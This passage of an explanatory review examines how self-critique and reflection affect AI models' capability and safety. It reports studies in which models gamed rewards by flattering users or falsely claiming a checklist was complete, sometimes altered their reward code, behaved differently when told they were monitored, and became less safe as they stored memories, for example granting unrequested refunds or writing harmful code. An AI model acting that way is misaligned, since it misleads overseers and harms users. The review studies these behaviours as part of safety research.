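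A model can fail a task 64 times in a row and still be capable of solving it. An agent with a 1.75% chance of success per attempt has a 32% chance of failing all 64, and one with a 3.29% chance of success has a 12% chance. The original model might therefore have already had these success rates. Testing it on as many attempts as the training used, about 2,560 per task, would settle this. A fourth task, from the Python code checker Pylint, gives stronger evidence of learning. The model started with two successes in 64 attempts (about 3%) and reached 12% after 40 updates and about 16% after 100.

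The training repeated one task and included its test output in the record, so the model could have learned facts about that task instead of a general lesson.

### Which actions changed

ROFT never directly rewards or penalizes an action, but it made correct steps more probable more often than incorrect ones. Light and colleagues took 254 old attempts and had GPT-6 Astra label each step as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. They measured whether training had made each step more probable. After ten updates of ROFT, 32.4% of correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21.2% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%.

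ROFT therefore favored correct steps, even though it made most correct and most incorrect steps less probable. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt, whereas a reflection can single out one bad decision. But the labels are another model's judgments. Light and colleagues also did not run this test on the model that imitated its own attempts, so correct steps might become relatively more probable under other kinds of training too.

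Changing the instructions for writing the explanations gave the most direct evidence that their content matters. In one version, the model had to explain after each success how it could have solved the task more directly without skipping necessary checks. The tasks, the instructions for solving them and the training method stayed the same, and nothing penalized long attempts. Around the tenth update, this version's attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer steps than the standard version's. Both successful and failed attempts were shorter, so the difference did not come only from giving up sooner on hard tasks.

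The success rate on these training tasks was also lower, at 58.4% compared with 61.6%. With 320 attempts in each group, that difference could be due to chance, or it could mean the model had learned to skip necessary work.

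## Does self-critique make a model's conduct safer or worse?

Developers also use self-critique to change a model's conduct, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request or reports its work honestly. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety, because an agent can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at recognizing which ones to refuse.

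### Criticizing answers against written principles

The best-known case for self-critique comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels marking which answers were harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The first stage worked like this:

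1. The model answers. When a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The program asks the model what is harmful about its answer, using one of 16 written principles picked at random. The model replies that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program asks for a version without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the idea.
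4. After up to four rounds of critique and revision, the researchers train a new model to give the revised answers to the original prompts.

In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and reinforcement learning favors the better ones.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by skipping step 2 and asking for a revision directly. A separate model, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, scored the results. Critiques clearly improved small models' revisions. They made no noticeable difference for large models, although the critiqued versions always scored slightly higher. The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers.

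The revision request already told the model to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content, and a large model could apparently follow that instruction without writing a critique first. The paper's list of contributions credits critiques with improving harmlessness but omits that the effect depends on model size.

The model also wrote its first answers without being asked to avoid harm, so a better first prompt might have produced much of the gain, as in one of the Self-Refine tasks. Further revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores but lowered the helpfulness scores.

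### Is moral self-correction more than following instructions?

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) put the request in the first prompt. One of their questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride and asks which was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A model that relies on stereotypes may pick the grandfather.

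Asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes and to reason about how to do so before answering cut its bias score by 84%. This ability appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters, although *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found it in smaller models. Although this is called "moral self-correction", the models never criticized a finished answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that clear instructions and reasoning can reduce bias, but it provides little evidence about the effects of reflecting on past behavior.

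Two other results suggest that the models were mostly following cues in the prompt. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to favor a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to favor the Black student. In a test about pronouns and occupations, large models could avoid gender stereotypes or reproduce real employment statistics, depending on the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues say either might be appropriate in some contexts, and they are cautiously optimistic because the models respond to such instructions.

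Later papers examine whether moral self-correction changes more than a model's output. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) proposes the "superficial hypothesis", that a model can follow a moral instruction without recognizing what was wrong with its output or changing its internal activity. It reports, among other evidence, that models failed to detect some toxic phrases and that some revisions only added text. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found models poor at making moral distinctions and at using outside feedback. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the superficial hypothesis, and suggests that self-correction works because models saw similar conversations during training.

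Models have some ability to recognize harmful text. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) interrupted models every 32 tokens to ask whether the text so far was harmful. Even a version of Llama 3.1 8B without extensive safety training distinguished harmful from harmless text reasonably well. A model may therefore have this ability but not use it until asked a specific question.

Some newer methods supply that question or the missing information. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained a model that handles images and text to check its answers against an explicit safety policy. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the average share of safe responses rose from below 40% before reflection to over 90% after. But both figures come from the same trained model, which could have learned to refuse only after reflecting. A comparison with a model trained to refuse immediately would show whether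 the reflection helped.

In *STAR-S* (2026), models that reflected on safety rules still gave harmful answers to some difficult requests. The training program then added a hint that the request was harmful and that the earlier reasoning might be flawed. As in the experiments on reasoning, the model needed outside information when its own judgment had failed.

### When the feedback rewards the wrong thing

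Reflection moves a model's work toward whatever the feedback rewards, so better reflection can make the result worse if the feedback rewards something other than what people want. Pan, He and colleagues tested this on college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). One copy of a model acted as author and another as judge. The judge used a rubric to score each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then the author rewrote it. The two copies did this five times for each of 23 essays in four settings. Three people graded each version without seeing its history, and no grader saw two versions from the same sequence.

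When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged essays, its ratings rose well above human ratings, which fell on the last revision. Human raters mostly agreed with it only about grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. Their ratings for depth of ideas, detail and style leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the same essays without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones, so the model overrated the essays only when it had seen the revisions. The gap between model and human ratings also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A practical remedy would be to have a fresh copy of the model grade the final draft. GPT-4 inflated its ratings less, and human ratings of its later drafts improved.

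McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied more serious misconduct in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. Their models attempted a task, saw a numerical reward, reflected on how to raise it and tried again with the whole history in the prompt. The tasks rewarded behavior the user would not want, such as flattering a bad poet or falsely reporting that a checklist was complete, and honest work could not earn the reward.

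On one version of the checklist task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the task in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with repeated reflection. GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of single attempts. Across the other models tested (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), the rate with reflection was as high as 97%, and more capable models tended to game the task in fewer attempts. None of the untrained models altered the code that calculated its reward, the most extreme behavior tested.

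Extra attempts probably don't explain GPT-4o mini's result. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts implies a rate probably below 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts would produce gaming in at most about 0.3% of runs. But McKee-Reid and colleagues had no control in which the model saw its reward and tried again without reflecting. Seeing the low reward may have been enough to lead the models to gaming. The design also left them no honest way to succeed, so the result shows what models can discover through reflection under pressure, but not how often they would game the reward in ordinary work.

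McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on successful attempts. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, the trained model altered its own reward in two of three repetitions, though very rarely. It never did so when the training data came from single attempts. The training was small in scale and results varied a lot between runs, so they caution against applying the results to commercial training.

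*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same ability to have a model revise a flawed specification instead of exploiting it. This could help if the model can infer what the specification's writer intended. An overseer would still want to check the new version, because the model will try to satisfy it from then on.

The essay experiment used 2023 models and the checklist experiment used 2024 models, and neither seems to have been repeated on current ones. The closest newer study is *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), in which agents with persistent memory played ten consecutive games of Wordle and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover the cheat, and were much more likely to cheat in a game if they had cheated in an earlier one. Keeping a record can therefore preserve bad strategies as well as good ones. However, the experiment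 doesn't isolate the effect of written reflection, and some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start.

### Safety lost as lessons accumulate

An agent may also become less safe when nobody provokes it and its past tasks were harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). In their main test of memory, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software issues for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked the agent to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in the prompt.

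The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced a working harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only, and that it had to decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9% and cut harmful results to 13.1%. The test had no placebo, so it can't show on its own whether the advice caused the change or any long technical text would have had the same effect.

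Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings rewarded a shortcut. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds nobody had requested because its memory showed that refunds had earned high ratings. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. With them, the rate of unsafe answers averaged 71.8% across seven models, and the warning about treating memories as references reduced it to 51.4%.

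The researchers planted the experiences in these cases, but the same problem appeared when an agent collected its own. Across 100 simulated customer conversations, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. A single rewarded mistake seems to have caused the decline. Shortly before it, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

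*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) ran the 40-case test on 11 models, including several from late 2025. This is the most direct repeat on newer models of any result in this section. The table shows six of these models, with the percentage of unsafe answers averaged across sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case accounts for about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety prompt |
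|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Grok-4 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-max | 12.5 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ten of the 11 models got much worse with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, so the effect is not inevitable. The safety prompt helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Unlike in 2025, most models were already unsafe in some sales cases without memory, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the models used. These models are about a year old, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

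*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the length that lessons add to an agent's instructions. The agents used ReasoningBank to collect lessons from harmless tasks, then received harmful requests. In the control condition, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length. On a web browsing test, five models carried out an average of 41.2% of harmful requests without lessons or extra instructions, 42.6% with the extra instructions and 53.4% with lessons. On household tasks, the averages were 23.3%, 22.7% and 29.9%. Lessons increased harmful behavior in all five models on both tests.

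Many of the same researchers had found that replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with irrelevant text had little effect on ordinary success. Apparently, advice too vague to help an agent complete a task can still make it more willing to act. The lessons recorded how to get things done and, because they came from harmless tasks, gave no examples of when to stop. Longer instructions are an imperfect control, though. Lessons from an unrelated kind of task would test more directly whether the content of past experience or just its format makes the agent less cautious.

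Greater competence explains some of the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined cases where an agent had become unsafe after reading lessons. In up to 17% of the web cases and 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's commands. Before that, the agent had been safe only because it couldn't carry out the request. Any method that improves an agent's skill may have this effect.

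Adding records of refusals to the memory largely prevented GPT-4o from becoming less safe, but the agent also became too cautious and completed fewer harmless tasks.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of storing answers separately from the effect of rewarding bad ones. They gave models memories that mixed sound and misleading advice, then asked three related questions in a row and stored each answer. For Qwen3-235B, the share of harmful answers was 76.9% on both the first and third questions. When a simulated user praised risky answers and criticized cautious ones, the share rose from 76.9% to 83.1%. On tasks with software tools, it rose even without this user, from 77.1% to 83.1%, and with the user it rose from 74.7% to 90.4%.

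On the questions, a tool that let the agent correct its memories worked better than a safety prompt. Qwen3-235B's third-round score fell to 16.7% without biased feedback and 26.9% with it, compared with 45.4% and 53.7% under the safety prompt. On the tool tasks, at least 70% of the answers were still harmful with the correction tool. Because the researchers planted the misleading memories, these rates don't predict how often an agent would harm someone in normal use.

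### Can an overseer rely on written reflections?

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make a model's reasoning more transparent. An overseer who reads an agent's reflections might learn of a problem early. In one of McKee-Reid and colleagues' examples, which they say they selected, a model first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After seeing its low reward, it wrote a reflection that included a plan to claim the checklist was complete, which would have warned a reader before the model carried out the plan.

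Other records were harder to interpret. In many cases the models' reasoning was less coherently deceptive, and some tried to help by completing the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late. The models had been told they could reason in a private space that neither the user nor the training process could see. Agents may be less candid in notes they expect someone to read.

A reflection can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, as the desk-lamp note in the Reflexion experiments probably was. Training that never checks whether reflections are true can make this problem worse. The methods of Bensal and colleagues and of Light and colleagues give no more reward for an accurate reflection than for one that is merely useful.

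Feedback from users can also make a model less honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that four open models, after training on conversations favored by biased users, became more likely to contradict under pressure what they had said when asked neutrally. In an earlier test from the same project, models labeled the safety of their own answers when false labels could have helped them avoid restrictions. They showed no overt sign of strategic mislabeling. But in a related test, some advanced reasoning models changed their behavior moderately depending on whether the prompt described them as monitored.

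Developers can instead train models directly to report honestly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a separate "confession" after its main answer. Training rewards the confession's honesty separately from the model's performance on the task, so the model can admit misconduct without losing reward. In the researchers' tests, these confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. With another method, models trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives that researchers had given them. *Split Personality Training* itself trains an add-on set of weights to produce the honest report. These weights are switched off while the main model works, so training them can't change the main model's behavior.

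Even a fairly honest agent's notes can mislead if they leave things out. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of its attempts and admits to half of these. Its notes would contain admissions at the same rate as those of an agent that misbehaves in 1% and admits to everything. An overseer can tell the two apart only by checking a sample of attempts against automatic records, such as logs of the commands that ran and the files that changed.

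Those records show what the agent did, but not why. If a customer-service agent writes that it gave a refund out of goodwill, the overseer can test that explanation by removing the high ratings from its memory and seeing whether the refunds stop. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, removing the memories eliminated the unsafe answers, which is stronger evidence of what caused them than any explanation the agents could have written.
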